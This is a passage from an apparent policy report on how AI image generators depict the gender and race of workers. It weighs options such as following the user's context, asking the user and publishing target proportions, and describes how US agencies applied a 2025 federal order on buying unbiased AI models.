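That standard is low, since a model that drew software developers as 20% women, their real share in the US, would pass about 99% of the time. GPT-4o passed on gender for only 46% of its single-person prompts. Not all of those prompts named a job, but the result suggests that GPT-4o's images often had less gender variety than the real workforce, and were even further from equal shares.

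**Following the user's context** would have prevented the Gemini errors, and it suits requests such as a picture of nurses for a hospital in Lagos. But many prompts give little context, and guessing the rest can introduce a stereotype. *BAFIS* reports that the share of White people drawn by Stable Diffusion 3 Medium rose from 68% to 97% when the prompts were in German instead of English, and treats this as stronger bias. Someone who wants pictures to fit the user's country might call part of the increase sensible, though 97% would still leave out many people who work in Germany. A user's location can also mislead, since a teacher in Germany may need pictures for a lesson about Brazil.

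**Asking the user** leaves the decision with the person who knows what the picture is for. It works best when the choice matters, as in a recruitment brochure, but would be tiresome for every casual request. When software requests thousands of pictures automatically, there may be nobody to ask. Users might also choose the stereotype, as participants did when Kay and colleagues had them pick a picture for a business presentation. Showing users several different workers to choose from would be less intrusive, but the developer would still have to decide which ones.

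A sensible policy could combine some of these by having the model follow any facts in the prompt, then vary whatever the prompt leaves open according to proportions the developer publishes for each job. People would still argue about the proportions, but outsiders could test whether the model met them, which they can't do with a promise to show a relevant range of people.

### The US rule on federal purchases

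The July 2025 order requires US federal agencies to buy only language models that answer factual questions truthfully and don't favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The White House counts "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as part of DEI. The order doesn't specify what mix of people a model should show.

The order's requirements cover language models, although its first example concerns pictures. In the official guidance for agencies, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025) says that agencies buying image generators should use the guidance "where practicable" to decide what documents to request. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the government extends it. It doesn't apply to private customers, though a developer that sells everyone the same model might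 change the model for them too.

The order could still affect pictures when a language model rewrites the prompt. The order prohibits developers from intentionally building in ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them, and vendors can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing the model's instructions. A published instruction to vary the workers in pictures might therefore be acceptable where a hidden one would not be. It's unclear whether the truthfulness requirement applies to a picture of an imaginary doctor, because a request for one isn't obviously a request for factual information.

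Federal agencies were applying the order in different ways by October 2026. The Pentagon called compliance mandatory in a memo of 20 October and supplied contract templates that buyers can adapt (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, dropped most of the "unbiased AI principles" wording from its contract clause (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Its contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to have their language models answer factually.

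The clause also lets the government test those models for bias, and contractors have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias. If an update made a model write about more female surgeons, the baseline would determine whether that counted as an increase.
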